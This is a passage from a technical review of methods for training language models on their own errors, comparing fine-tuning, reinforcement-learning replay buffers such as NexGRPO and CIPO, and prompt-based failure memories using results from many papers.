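| None | 56.6 | 49.4 | 66.3 |
| All logged cases (40% poisoned) | 64.4 | 55.1 | 76.9 |
| Logged failures plus random clean examples | 68.5 | 58.6 | 81.7 |
| Clean examples only | 71.2 | 62.6 | 82.5 |
| Failures selected by the agent, with related cases | 72.2 | 61.7 | 86.2 |

Training on clean examples alone scored within one point of training on the agent's selection, a difference of about six questions. It also scored higher than training on failures mixed with random clean examples. The training sets differed in size as well as content, so this isn't a fair comparison of errors with ordinary data. Still, the results suggest that much of the benefit of retraining on failures can come from practising the task, so a developer should compare any repair with a run on ordinary examples of the same number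 and length.

Imperfect corrections made retraining much worse. In a simulation, about 30% of the noisy failures went uncorrected and many poisoned questions received wrong answers. Indiscriminate retraining lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first noisy batch.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning, training two models with GRPO on a mixture of discovered failures and questions the models already answered correctly. Accuracy on error-prone questions rose most with 150 to 200 training examples. The gains shrank slightly with more examples, perhaps because many of the failures were too similar. Scores on general benchmarks stayed stable, but the result doesn't show whether supervised training on the same mixture would keep them as stable.

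### Do confident errors cause more forgetting?

Fine-tuning pushes hardest on a token when the model confidently prefers another one. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that these tokens, which they call confident conflicts, cause most of the forgetting. They identify a training token as a confident conflict when the model gives it a low probability and its predictions have low entropy, meaning that nearly all the probability is on a few other tokens.

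They fine-tuned models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, mainly on 19,000 correct mathematical solutions written by a larger model. In a pilot experiment, they ignored the loss on tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, which nearly eliminated forgetting on their general benchmarks. But when they ignored the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score fell from 68.3% before training to 65.6%. The model evidently needed to train on some of the tokens where its predictions were confident.

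Their final method keeps every token but multiplies its loss by a weight:

weight = entropy of the 20 most probable tokens ÷ log 20

With this weighting, Qwen3-4B scored 69.3% in mathematics, compared with 69.4% after standard fine-tuning. Its average on three general tests fell from 81.1% to 80.1%, whereas standard fine-tuning lowered it to 76.5%. The pattern was similar for the 32-billion-parameter model, which lost 1.1 points of general performance instead of 3.2. Penalising drift from the original model, a method related to the weight penalties in the 2022 experiment, reduced forgetting in only one of the three models tested.

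The method weakens corrections to confident errors more than corrections to hesitant ones. In the simplified case, the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, "Canberra" 0.03 and "Melbourne" 0.02. The entropy is 0.23, so the weight is about 0.08, and the push towards "Canberra" falls from 0.97 to 0.08. In the hesitant case, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the weight is 0.35 and the push falls only from 0.65 to 0.23. The hesitant error therefore gets about three times the push of the confident one. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their method would protect confident mistakes and is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts.

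The experiment doesn't establish that correcting a confident error does more damage than correcting a hesitant one, because it compared tokens within ordinary training solutions, and many of the conflicts were probably differences of wording. In the paper's example, the model predicts "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron". Calling the object a ball is not a mistake, but training penalizes it as heavily as if it were.

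Developers can avoid at least some conflicts of wording by keeping corrections close to the model's own phrasing. Suppose the model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Training it on "Canberra serves as the nation's seat of government" changes its phrasing as well as the fact. The correction "The capital of Australia is Canberra" differs from the model's answer only in the city. Light revisions like those in *RESCUE* help for the same reason, but they can't remove the conflict over "Canberra", so the developer still has to check what else that correction changes.

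## Does replaying failed attempts help in reinforcement learning?

Replaying failed attempts has raised mathematics scores by a few points in several reinforcement learning experiments, when the developers chose the attempts carefully and used recent ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions the model sometimes answers correctly. Only one experiment sorted failures by confidence, and replaying only the most confident failures was barely better than no replay.

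A developer can replay a failure in several ways. Suppose a model is asked how many digits 8⁵ × 5¹⁰ × 15⁵ has. The product is 243 × 10¹⁵, so the answer is 18, but the model works through the algebra and then answers 11.

- Replaying the prompt means asking the question again and training on whatever the model now writes.
- Replaying the response means putting the old solution back into a GRPO group and penalising it again.
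- Replaying the opening means giving the model the first part of the wrong solution and rewarding it for reaching 18 from there.

### Penalising an old response again

The earlier replay systems for language models mostly stored successes. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *RLEP*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, collected correct solutions from the trained model, and then started again from the original one. This time each question got 16 fresh rollouts plus two stored correct solutions. The best accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 38.2% to 39.9%, and the second run matched the first run's best score after 135 steps instead of 380. (The saving looks smaller once the cost of the first run is included.)

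The team also tried adding wrong answers to the buffer and reports that this "produced no measurable improvement", but gives no figures. They attribute this to mistakes varying so much between models and stages of training that penalising old ones teaches the current model little. If the wrong answers, like the right ones, came from the fully trained model, the restarted model may not have been making those mistakes at all.

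*ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also replayed only successes, but was more selective. It favoured questions that the model gets right about half the time, and for each one replayed the stored solution with the lowest entropy under the current model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3% over six mathematics tests with this method, compared with 45.3% without replay.

Their case for training on questions of middling difficulty rests partly on a pilot experiment. They trained one model only on questions it got right up to 25% of the time, another on those it got right 25% to 75% of the time, and a third on easier ones. The second model improved the most. Their later comparison of sampling rules is less convincing. They weighted questions by a bell curve centred on a success rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of 1. Success rates only run from 0 to 1, so the curve is nearly flat, and a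 question the model gets right one time in eight still has 93% of the weight of one it gets right half the time. Increasing the standard deviation to 1.5 only raises that 93% to 97%, which should hardly matter, yet the average score fell by about two points, to 46.2%. Runs of this kind therefore probably differ by a couple of points through chance. If so, the similar score of 46.3% from centring the curve on harder questions is weak evidence against training on hard cases.

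Guo and colleagues set out to make failures worth replaying as well. Their system, NexGRPO, works as follows.

1. The model writes eight rollouts per question. The buffer stores the right ones, along with the wrong ones whose confidence is between 0.2 and 0.9. It also records the probability of every token at the time.
2. Replay starts once the model gets more than 35% of a batch right. From then on, half of each batch consists of replayed questions.
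3. For each of these, the system draws a stored right solution at random and looks for the stored wrong solution most similar to it. It measures similarity by comparing the model's average internal activations over the two texts.
4. It rescores the wrong solution with the current model. If the confidence has drifted out of the range, it discards that solution and picks another.
5. The right solution, the wrong one and six fresh rollouts form a group of eight, and GRPO computes their advantages as usual.

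The digits question is one of their examples. The wrong solution that paired best with a right one follows the same algebra and reaches 18, but then gives 11 as the closest of the "options", although the question has none. Its similarity is 0.935. Another failure also reaches 18 but then repeats a nonsense word until it hits the length limit, and its similarity is 0.738.

Including one stored right solution and one stored wrong solution in the group guarantees a training signal. If all six fresh rollouts fail, the stored success gets an advantage of +2.65, and if all six succeed, the stored failure gets −2.65. This requires at least one right solution to the question, which a model that answers "Sydney" every time would never produce.

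Guo and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 problems and reran the two methods that replay only successes. The table shows the average percentage accuracy on the six mathematics tests. The ExGRPO figure is lower than in the original study, which used 45,000 training problems.

| Method | Responses replayed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
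| Before training | – | 19.2 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| GRPO | None | 42.5 | 36.3 | 18.9 |
| RLEP | Right | 43.0 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
| ExGRPO | Right | 43.5 | 39.2 | 20.4 |
| NexGRPO | Right and wrong | 44.8 | 39.8 | 20.9 |

NexGRPO has the highest average for every model. But it replays a success next to each failure, so the fairer comparison is with ExGRPO, which it beats by 1.3, 0.6 and 0.5 points. The team doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, or how NexGRPO scores without the replayed failures. If chance can move an average by two points, these leads are suggestive at best. NexGRPO also took 24 hours to train, compared with 20 for GRPO and 21.5 for ExGRPO.

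On Llama, NexGRPO beat GRPO on average, but the results were mixed across tests. Nearly half of the gain came from OlympiadBench, where accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.6%. NexGRPO scored slightly below GRPO on AIME 2024 and on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. Outside mathematics, it did better on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (51.7% against 48.0%), and worse on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge (82.7% against 85.2%). Guo and colleagues suspect that penalties mostly add noise when a model is weak, and they suggest supervised fine-tuning first.

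Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 55.4% on three tests outside mathematics when trained with replayed failures, compared with 48.5% with GRPO. Most of that gain came from ARC-Challenge, on which the untrained model scored 17.3%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing on a four-choice test. Part of the improvement is therefore probably that the model learned to give its answer in a form the grader could read, which makes the gain weaker evidence than it first appears that replaying failures protects or improves other abilities.

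Removing parts of the system had uneven effects on the mathematics average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With randomly chosen failures instead of similar ones, the average was 42.6%, about the same as GRPO without replay. With the least similar failures, it was 41.5%. Both results fit the disappointing result in *RLEP*. Without the confidence filter, the average was 43.4%. Together, these results suggest that what a failure is paired with matters at least as much as its confidence.

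### Do the most confident failures help?

The filter removes failures at both extremes, so its overall effect can't show whether the confident ones are the problem. Guo and colleagues did vary the limits, and one of their buffers held only failures with a confidence of 0.8 or more. The table combines two of their charts. (One of the charts labels the best range as 0.2 to 0.8, while the rest of the paper gives 0.2 to 0.9.)

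| Confidence of stored failures | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 42.4% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 42.7% |
| 0 to 1 (no filter) | 43.5% |
| 0 to 0.9 | 43.1% |
| 0.2 to 1 | 43.7% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 44.1% |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 43.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 44.8% |

Storing only confident failures gave an average of 42.7%, just 0.2 points above GRPO without replay. This is the most direct evidence here on replaying confident failures, and it is discouraging. Removing the most confident failures from the unfiltered buffer lowered the average by 0.4 points, but removing them after the least confident had already been removed raised it by 1.1. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would cause both changes. Chance is a simpler explanation, since all the results lie within two and a half points of each other.

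A long solution can also score as confident because it repeats itself. Guo and colleagues found that their high-confidence failures were often stuck in a loop, where the repeated tokens are nearly certain and pull the geometric mean towards 1. They used a language model to classify 2,000 failures. It labelled 42.5% of those with very high or very low confidence as abnormal, meaning too repetitive, garbled or hallucinated to be useful, compared with 22% of those in the middle. The sample doesn't separate the two extremes.

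A confident failure in this experiment may be a solution that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit, which has little in common with confidently naming Sydney as Australia's capital. A developer who wants to test replay on confident errors should at least remove the repeating solutions first, and could measure confidence on only the tokens of the final answer.

### Recovering from a bad opening

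Replaying only the opening of a failed attempt avoids penalising old text. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) observed that a model learns almost nothing from questions it nearly always gets right, because GRPO has no failures to compare with the successes. They sampled 128 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics questions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and selected the 2,147 questions with one to seven failures.

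For each question, they took one wrong solution and cut it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They let the model continue from each cut 32 times. The model recovers less often from a longer wrong opening, so its success rate usually passes through 50%, where GRPO learns most, as the opening gets longer. They kept the opening whose success rate was closest to 50%, attached it to the question, and trained the model on its own continuations. The opening counts as part of the prompt, so training neither rewards nor penalises it.

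Training the model to continue from partway through its own wrong solutions raised its average over five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same questions gave 40.7%. Training on an equal number of new questions of medium difficulty gave 44.0%, so the old questions were about as useful as new ones when the model started from its own mistakes. Cutting every wrong solution in half gave 44.3%, so there was no need to search for the right place to cut. Adding the questions that the model still found difficult lowered the average to 42.3%.

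The training also changed how the model continues a partial solution. Kim and colleagues took 131 questions that every compared model sometimes answered correctly, and had each model continue from the first 30% of one of its own right or wrong solutions.

| Model | From the question alone | After a wrong opening | After a right opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on new medium questions | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
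| Trained on failed openings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The model trained on failed openings recovers from a bad start much more often, but it scores almost five points below the original model when the opening is good. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off. It is also clearly overcorrection, since the model saw only wrong openings in training and apparently learned to rely less on openings in general. Adding some correct openings to the training data would be an obvious remedy to try.

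These failures are nearly the opposite of confident errors, because the model answered the same questions correctly at least 121 times out of 128 and so was confident and correct, as measured by agreement among its answers. If the model nearly always gets a question wrong, starting from its own wrong opening would make success even rarer. Some related methods give the model the beginning of a correct solution for such questions, and Kim and colleagues describe their own approach as the inverse of those methods.

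### Correcting a complete attempt

*Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes CIPO, a method that shows the model a whole earlier attempt and trains it to do better.

1. The model answers 128 questions with eight rollouts each, as in ordinary GRPO.
2. The system picks some recent attempts, both wrong and right, preferring questions on which the model got between three and six of the eight rollouts right.
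3. It builds a new prompt from the question and the attempt, with a note that the attempt's correctness is unknown, and samples eight new solutions.
4. A right solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the attempt was right and the new solution is wrong, the reward is −1.
5. The update uses the ordinary rollouts and the corrections together.

Correct attempts initially make up 30% of the mix. Their share can rise to 80% if the model keeps turning them into incorrect ones, and falls to as little as 20% while it leaves them unchanged.

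With Qwen3-4B, CIPO averaged 64.4% on six mathematics tests, against 59.8% for GRPO. Corrections double the number of solutions the model writes per step, so the team also ran GRPO on twice as many questions at a time, which gave 59.7%. None of these tests showed the model an earlier attempt, so practice at correction improved its first answers too. On a test of correcting mathematical solutions, accuracy rose from 67.6% before training to 70.7% with GRPO and 75.4% with CIPO. The model didn't get better at correcting commonsense answers, where accuracy went from 49.1% to 48.7%.

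The gains depended largely on the safeguards. Without the penalty for turning a correct attempt into a wrong one, the average fell to 57.4%, below what GRPO reached without corrections. With a fixed, equal mix of correct and wrong attempts, it was 60.2%. Ren and colleagues attribute both drops to overcorrection, which seems plausible given how failed openings affected the model that Kim and colleagues trained.

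CIPO rarely addresses the most persistent errors. If the model wrongly answers "Sydney" in all eight attempts at a question, that question falls outside the preferred range and is used only when too few others are available. Even then, the prompt doesn't indicate that the answer is wrong, so the model would have to notice the error itself. Gemma mostly failed to do this in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

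*MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) targets these cases. It trains models to write low-level programs for graphics processors, a task on which whole groups of rollouts often fail. It puts each failed group in a buffer and turns it into a repair task, in which the model tries again with a prompt that includes information from running the failed code, such as a compiler error or an output of the wrong shape. MusaCoder combines this buffer with a new data pipeline and two other techniques for stabilising training, so we can't tell how much the buffer contributed to its strong overall results.

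The approach would suit confident errors because the evidence of a mistake comes from outside the model, so the model doesn't have to be unsure of its answer first. A compiler can't check answers to trivia questions, but a developer with an answer key can at least tell the model that "Sydney" is wrong. If this feedback helps as much as Gemma's own flagging did, some groups in which every attempt used to fail would contain a success for GRPO to reward. No experiment described here tests this on confident errors.

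### Training only on failed prompts

The simplest form of replay keeps the question and discards the old response. Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) built the training sets for *Reflect, Retry, Reward* this way, by asking each model every question up to 64 times and keeping the questions it had failed. A question that the model gets right 80% of the time could still be included, so the sets contain failures regardless of the model's confidence.

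In training, the model attempts a stored question again. If it fails, it is told so in a prompt and asked to explain briefly what went wrong. It then retries with its explanation in the context. If the retry succeeds, GRPO rewards only the tokens of the explanation. The team didn't reward the successful answer because they wanted the model to get better at diagnosing mistakes in general instead of memorising solutions.

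The experiments covered choosing and filling in function calls, and Countdown, a puzzle of combining three or four numbers to reach a target. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B's first-try accuracy rose from 31.7% to 41.6%, and its accuracy after a retry rose from 38.0% to 50.3%. Averaged over the models, first-try accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points on function calls and 12 on Countdown, even though training had rewarded only the explanations. Training one Llama model took fewer than 2,000 different questions.

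The team trained only on failed questions, rather than the full sets, to save computation. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from a buffer of failed prompts alone, but not whether that buffer is better than an ordinary sample of the same size.

Bensal and colleagues checked for forgetting, which is unusual. They tested ten trained models on four general benchmarks covering broad knowledge, commonsense and two levels of mathematics. Of the 40 scores, only three fell by more than one percentage point, and several rose slightly. The largest drops were in Qwen2.5-7B trained on Countdown, from 84.2% to 82.1% on school mathematics and from 42.3% to 40.3% on competition problems.

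That loss is small relative to the gains, and there are reasons to expect a small one. The models trained on their own text, the updates applied only to the explanations, and a penalty discouraged drift from the original model. But the training never showed a model a correct first attempt, so the models got no practice at leaving a good answer alone. In CIPO, that practice added several points.

### When stored responses go stale

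An earlier version of the model wrote the responses in the replay buffer. NexGRPO compares each token's current probability with the recorded one, so GRPO's cap on updates accounts for changes made by earlier replays. RLEP compares the current model with the model just before the update, so its comparison doesn't include how much earlier replays have already changed the response's probability.

Several of the experiments compared fresh material with stale.

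| Method | Stale | Fresh |
|---|---|---|
| CIPO | Attempts collected before training: 60.5% | Recent attempts: 64.4% |
| NexGRPO | Failures not rescored before use: 43.8% | Rescored: 44.8% |
| Failed openings | Same openings for another 600 steps: no gain on 44.5% | New openings from the improved model: 45.0% |

The differences for NexGRPO and for failed openings are small enough to be chance, but all three differences are in the same direction. The effect is large in CIPO, where correcting attempts from before training left the model only 0.6 points above plain GRPO. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the model correcting mistakes it was still making. This suggests that storing the question in a failure buffer and sampling a new wrong answer when needed may be safer than storing the old one.

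Too much replay can do harm even if the individual responses are good. Zhan and colleagues got the best results when replayed questions made up half of each batch. At three quarters, the model did worse than with no replay. They think it exploited old solutions at the expense of finding new ones. They also replay low-entropy solutions, which raises the same concern because it makes the model still more certain of what it already finds likely. If this goes far enough, the model collapses, and its rollouts for a question become nearly identical.

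To counter this, they changed the formula for replayed responses. In place of the capped ratio w of current to recorded probability, they use

w ÷ (w + 0.1)

When a token in a stored success has fallen to a tenth of its recorded probability, this formula gives it about three times as much weight in the update as a token whose probability hasn't changed. The plain ratio would give it a tenth as much. Replay therefore mostly reinforces the parts of a good solution that the model has become less likely to produce, and does little to reinforce the parts it is still as likely to produce.

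Replay also repeats grading mistakes. Zhan and colleagues noticed a model writing pointless blocks of code in its answers to mathematics questions, and traced this to stored solutions that had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The checker had marked these solutions correct, so replaying them kept rewarding the code. A failure buffer can repeat the opposite mistake. If the checker rejects a sound solution because of how the answer is written, ordinary GRPO penalises it once, but replay penalises it every time the case comes up.

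## Can stored failures be replayed in the prompt instead?

A developer can replay failures in the prompt without changing the weights. In several experiments, this raised scores on new questions. It also can't make the model permanently forget anything, since deleting the added text restores the original model. But some agents did far worse with instructions they had written from their own experience than with no instructions, and small models became more likely to repeat a failed action when the prompt quoted it word for word. Only one of the experiments below chose failures by the model's confidence.

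One design stores each failure with its correction and adds the most similar cases to the prompt when a new question arrives. For a question about Turkey's capital, the prompt might include the correction that Australia's capital is Canberra. The other design reruns failed tasks and has a language model turn the mistakes into a playbook of general rules, such as "a country's capital is often not its largest city". It includes the whole playbook in every prompt.

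### Retrieving similar failures

*Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes an early memory of this kind for a model that wrote plans for everyday goals. One plan, for seeing an alligator, allowed getting in the car and driving to the zoo to happen in either order. A person wrote general advice ("Get in a car before driving"), and the system stored it with the faulty plan. When a later plan closely resembled a stored one, a second model used the stored advice to edit the new plan.

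The second model made exactly the expected edit 38% of the time when given the right advice directly, against 3.5% for a version trained without advice. To test the memory, the team rewrote 72 test plans, mostly by analogy (a bus became a train). The system made the exact edit in about 17% of these with remembered advice, 7% with no advice and 22% with the right advice supplied directly. These percentages are roughly 12, 5 and 16 plans, so the result is promising but small. Advice from a plan with similar wording but a different error cut the score on the main test to 3%, which erased the benefit. The search therefore has to find cases with the same error, which similar wording doesn't reliably indicate.

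Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning*, came closest to replaying confident errors. They scored each labelled example by

misconfidence = highest probability of any wrong label ÷ probability of the right label

If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 and "Canberra" 0.03, the score is about 32. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.35, the score is about 1.3. The method starts with 16 random examples in the prompt and scores a pool of 500 others. It then replaces eight of the 16 with the highest scorers, shown with their correct labels. On 13 classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, GPT-3.5 scored about 4% higher than with other ways of choosing examples. Repeating the replacement gave unstable results, so the method does it only once.

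When a task has only two labels, a high misconfidence score always means a confident error. On open-ended questions, an error can score high even when the model had little confidence in it. In the earlier table of six invented cases, the village church scores about 30, although the model gave its answer a probability of only 0.06, while Sydney scores about 18. A developer who wants confident errors would need a confidence threshold as well. The method is also likely to pick mislabelled examples, as other rules that favour confident errors do.

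Zhao and Yu (*The Value of Being Wrong*, 2026) tested replay in the prompt most thoroughly, using models that answer questions about images.

1. The model answers every labelled example three times. If the majority answer is wrong, the example goes into the buffer with both the right answer and the wrong one.
2. For a new image, the model gives a first answer, for instance "brick" for a concrete building.
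3. The system finds 8 to 12 ordinary examples with similar images, and 4 to 8 stored failures whose wrong answers are closest in meaning to "brick".
4. The prompt shows both groups with their right answers, introduces the failures as tricky examples, and asks the question again.

The buffer stores wrong answers that won a majority vote, which excludes some one-off mistakes but is a much weaker filter than a confidence threshold. Searching the buffer by wrong answer works because mistakes recur. On photographs of birds, 94% of one model's errors on new images repeated a confusion between species that it had already made. On open-ended questions, only 3% of errors matched an earlier one because the same mistake can be worded in many ways, so the search compares meanings.

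The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Examples in the prompt | Bird species | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Similar images | 81.2% | 43.2% |
| Similar images and random failures | 81.2% | 42.9% |
| Similar images and matched failures | 82.6% | 47.8% |

Ordinary examples account for most of the improvement. Random failures added nothing, while matched failures added 1.4 points on birds and 4.6 on open-ended questions. The last prompt is longer than the second, but 32 ordinary examples reached only 82.2% on birds and 43.7% on open-ended questions, so length doesn't explain the gain on the latter.

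Across four models and four tests, the method beat the strongest earlier method by an average of 3.1 points. More than half of that lead came from VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about photos they took. About a third of the questions have no answer. On VizWiz, the method also changes the model's answer to "unanswerable" if at least half the examples in the prompt have that label, a step that has little to do with replaying failures. The average lead on the other three tests is 1.8 points.

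Zhao and Yu also checked whether failures make better examples in general. They split the labelled bird photographs into 1,113 that the model classified correctly and 4,881 that it got wrong, then drew ordinary examples from only one group. Accuracy was 80% with the failures and 46% with the successes. But the model had failed on every photograph of 77 of the 200 species, so the successes included no examples of those birds. For species with at least four photographs in each group, accuracy was 92% with the successes and 83% with the failures. The failures were useful because they covered the species the model always got wrong, but they were otherwise worse examples. Pandia and colleagues similarly found that coverage of the data mattered more than difficulty in fine-tuning.

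A buffer from one model also worked reasonably well for another. When Zhao and Yu swapped buffers among five models, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.2 to +1.7 points on birds (average +0.2) and from −2.0 to +0.5 points on open-ended questions (average −0.7). Gemma-3-4B lost the most on open-ended questions, where every borrowed buffer made it less accurate. A developer can probably keep an old buffer for a while after switching models, though collecting new errors is safer.

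This kind of search may suit confident errors well, because if a model answers "Istanbul" every time, the search will reliably retrieve the cases where "Istanbul" was wrong, even if the model never doubts its answer. The danger is overcorrection, where the model abandons a correct answer. If the question is about Turkey's largest city, "Istanbul" is right, but the search still fills the prompt with warnings against it. Zhao and Yu report overall accuracy, which includes these errors but doesn't show how common they are.

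### Should the prompt show the wrong answer?

Zhao and Yu's prompt never shows the stored wrong answer, which serves only to find the case. An experiment on agents suggests that this is a wise precaution, at least for small models. When an agent's action fails, the surrounding software usually leaves the action in the transcript, adds the error message and lets the model continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how this changes the chance of a repeat:

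corrective gain = log(probability of the failed action before the failure) − log(its probability afterwards)

The gain should be positive if the error message helps. On simulated office tasks, it was negative for all six models tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. It was also negative for the three models tested on repairing Python programs. On the office tasks, Gumaan compared the probability of the failed action with those of the right action and two other wrong ones. The failed action's share of the total rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. When the models always chose the most probable token, they produced the exact failed action in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

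The models could have misread the error messages or copied text from the prompt. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had been recorded. The effect hardly shrank, and the presence of the failed action alone accounted for 83% of it. Neither a more informative error message nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. Quoting the failed call a second time in the error message roughly doubled the probability of a repeat.

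Replacing the failed action with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the failed action. (The description may still help the model find the right one.)

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 office tasks on its own.

| What the model sees after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure |
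|---|---|---|
| The failed action and the error | 42% | 31% |
| The same, plus "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% |
| A description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| Nothing, because the software deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% |
| The failed action and the error, with exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failure led to the most repetition. The model always chose its most probable token, so the same prompt led to the same action. Random sampling would usually break such a loop, but it would do little for a confident error, since a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 will usually output "Sydney" again.

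The description and the block both reduced repeats, but the model solved no more tasks with either. With the "do not repeat" instruction, it solved four more tasks, though repeats did not clearly fall. These differences in success are hard to interpret because the test used only 24 tasks and one very small model. About 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the software needed a call, and rearranging the transcript would not fix that.

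The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, so it may not exist in current large models. The experiment also tested immediate retries, so it is only indirect evidence about storing a failure and showing it later, before a different question. CIPO and MusaCoder, which show models their complete failed attempts, did raise scores, but they trained the models to correct those attempts.

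Still, an entry loses little by leaving out the wrong answer. An entry that reads "You answered Sydney. That is wrong, so do not answer Sydney" repeats the wrong answer and never gives the right one. A better entry would be "The capital of Australia is Canberra. An earlier answer gave the largest city instead." The buffer can keep "Sydney" in a separate field for searching and scoring. The model needs to see what it wrote to correct some mistakes, such as one wrong value in a long command. Gumaan expects descriptions of the mistake to work worst in such cases, and quoting only the faulty part may be a reasonable compromise.

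### Rerunning failures to revise a playbook

Vassilyev and colleagues have the agent attempt failed tasks again, so the buffer doesn't need to supply old wrong answers. In each round, half the tasks come at random from the failure buffer and half from the training set. The agent attempts them with the current playbook, then Claude Opus 4.6 diagnoses the failures and adds, changes or deletes individual playbook entries. A task leaves the buffer after a run of passes or a run of failures, though the paper doesn't give the length of either run.

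The team ran 30 rounds with each of two agents, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano, on three benchmarks. In AppWorld, which has a normal and a harder test set, an agent writes code to operate simulated phone apps. BrowseComp+ consists of research questions that require many searches. In RewardBench2, the agent picks the best of several responses to a prompt. The fairest comparison is with ACE, the same loop without replay, because the loop alone improved most scores.

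| Test and agent | Starting playbook | Loop without replay | Loop with replay | Effect of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld normal, Gemini | 78.0 | 83.3 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| AppWorld normal, GPT | 81.5 | 86.9 | 82.7 | −4.2 |
| AppWorld harder, Gemini | 64.3 | 69.1 | 73.1 | +4.0 |
| AppWorld harder, GPT | 75.8 | 80.7 | 81.8 | +1.1 |
| BrowseComp+, Gemini | 28.9 | 37.3 | 40.0 | +2.7 |
| BrowseComp+, GPT | 40.7 | 50.0 | 47.3 | −2.7 |
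| RewardBench2, Gemini | 75.9 | 79.2 | 80.4 | +1.2 |
| RewardBench2, GPT | 67.2 | 62.7 | 65.4 | +2.7 |

Replay helped in six of the eight cases, with an average gain of 0.75 points. It helped Gemini on all four tests and GPT on two. Most of the differences are small. On BrowseComp+, for example, 2.7 points is four questions out of 150.

Replay looks more valuable inside the full system, which adds five other techniques, such as running each task several times to compare successes with failures. Removing replay from that system lowered the score in six of eight cases, by 5 points on average. The largest drop was for GPT on BrowseComp+, from 51.3% to 33.3%, which is below the starting playbook's score. This was also one of the two cases where replay did harm when used alone. Replay alone mainly helped Gemini, but nearly all of its benefit in the full system went to GPT.

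The techniques may interact in this way, but growing a playbook is also very unpredictable. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, used ACE to grow three playbooks from the same AppWorld tasks in different orders. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the playbooks scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0, compared with 78.4 for no playbook. That version of ACE never removes an entry, so it may be less stable than the one Vassilyev and colleagues used. Even so, if changing the task order can move a score by 50 points, confirming a one-to-four-point effect from replay would take many repeated runs.

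Editing a playbook can also cause forgetting. Vassilyev and colleagues followed 57 AppWorld tasks through the 30 rounds with Gemini. Under every version of the loop, Gemini solved each task at some point, but it never solved more than 93% of them with a single playbook. With replay, it failed an unusually large share of the tasks it had recently solved, but it usually solved them again later because each failed task can return to the buffer. Replay therefore seems to help more with recovering old skills than with preventing their loss.

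### How written rules overfit

On RewardBench2, GPT scored lower after the loop without replay than with the starting playbook, and replay recovered only part of the loss. Vassilyev and colleagues blame over-instruction, in which step-by-step rules learned from failures interfere with a task that calls for judgement. Showing the diagnosing model successes alongside failures raised GPT's score to 77.8%, perhaps because the comparison helped the diagnosing model identify which criteria separated good judgements from bad ones.

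A single odd case can also produce a bad rule. In a run that Yuan and Qian describe, the system had to name the actor who had played Marty McFly and co-hosted an awards ceremony. It answered "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key had "Michael Andrew Fox". Most people would accept the system's answer. A rule to always give a person's full name would fix this case but cause errors in many others.

To limit such rules, Yuan and Qian's system writes four kinds of new case for each type of failure. The first asks for another actor's full name, so the rule should apply, while the second asks for Whoopi Goldberg's professional name, so it should not. The third keeps the clues about Fox but asks for the name he uses professionally, and the fourth adds several people with similar names as distractors. These cases show the system where a rule stops applying, which the original failure can't do by itself.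 They account for the last 4 points of the gain reported earlier.

Rules written from failures alone are also likely to break answers that were already right. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), which has a model judge cases against a written policy, attributes this to rules that match keywords shared by cases in different categories. Its method gives every rule a "do not apply when" clause, checks exceptions first, and counts how many cases each rule fixes and how many it breaks. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a model writes its own playbook for leading group tasks. If the model uses a sound rule in the wrong place, the repair also adds a condition that switches the rule off. If two rules conflict and the model follows the wrong one, the repair states which takes precedence.

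Such conditions work for mistakes of method, but often not for isolated facts. For example, a condition can specify the countries whose largest city is also the capital only by listing them. For the Sydney error, retrieving the fact is probably safer than writing a rule.

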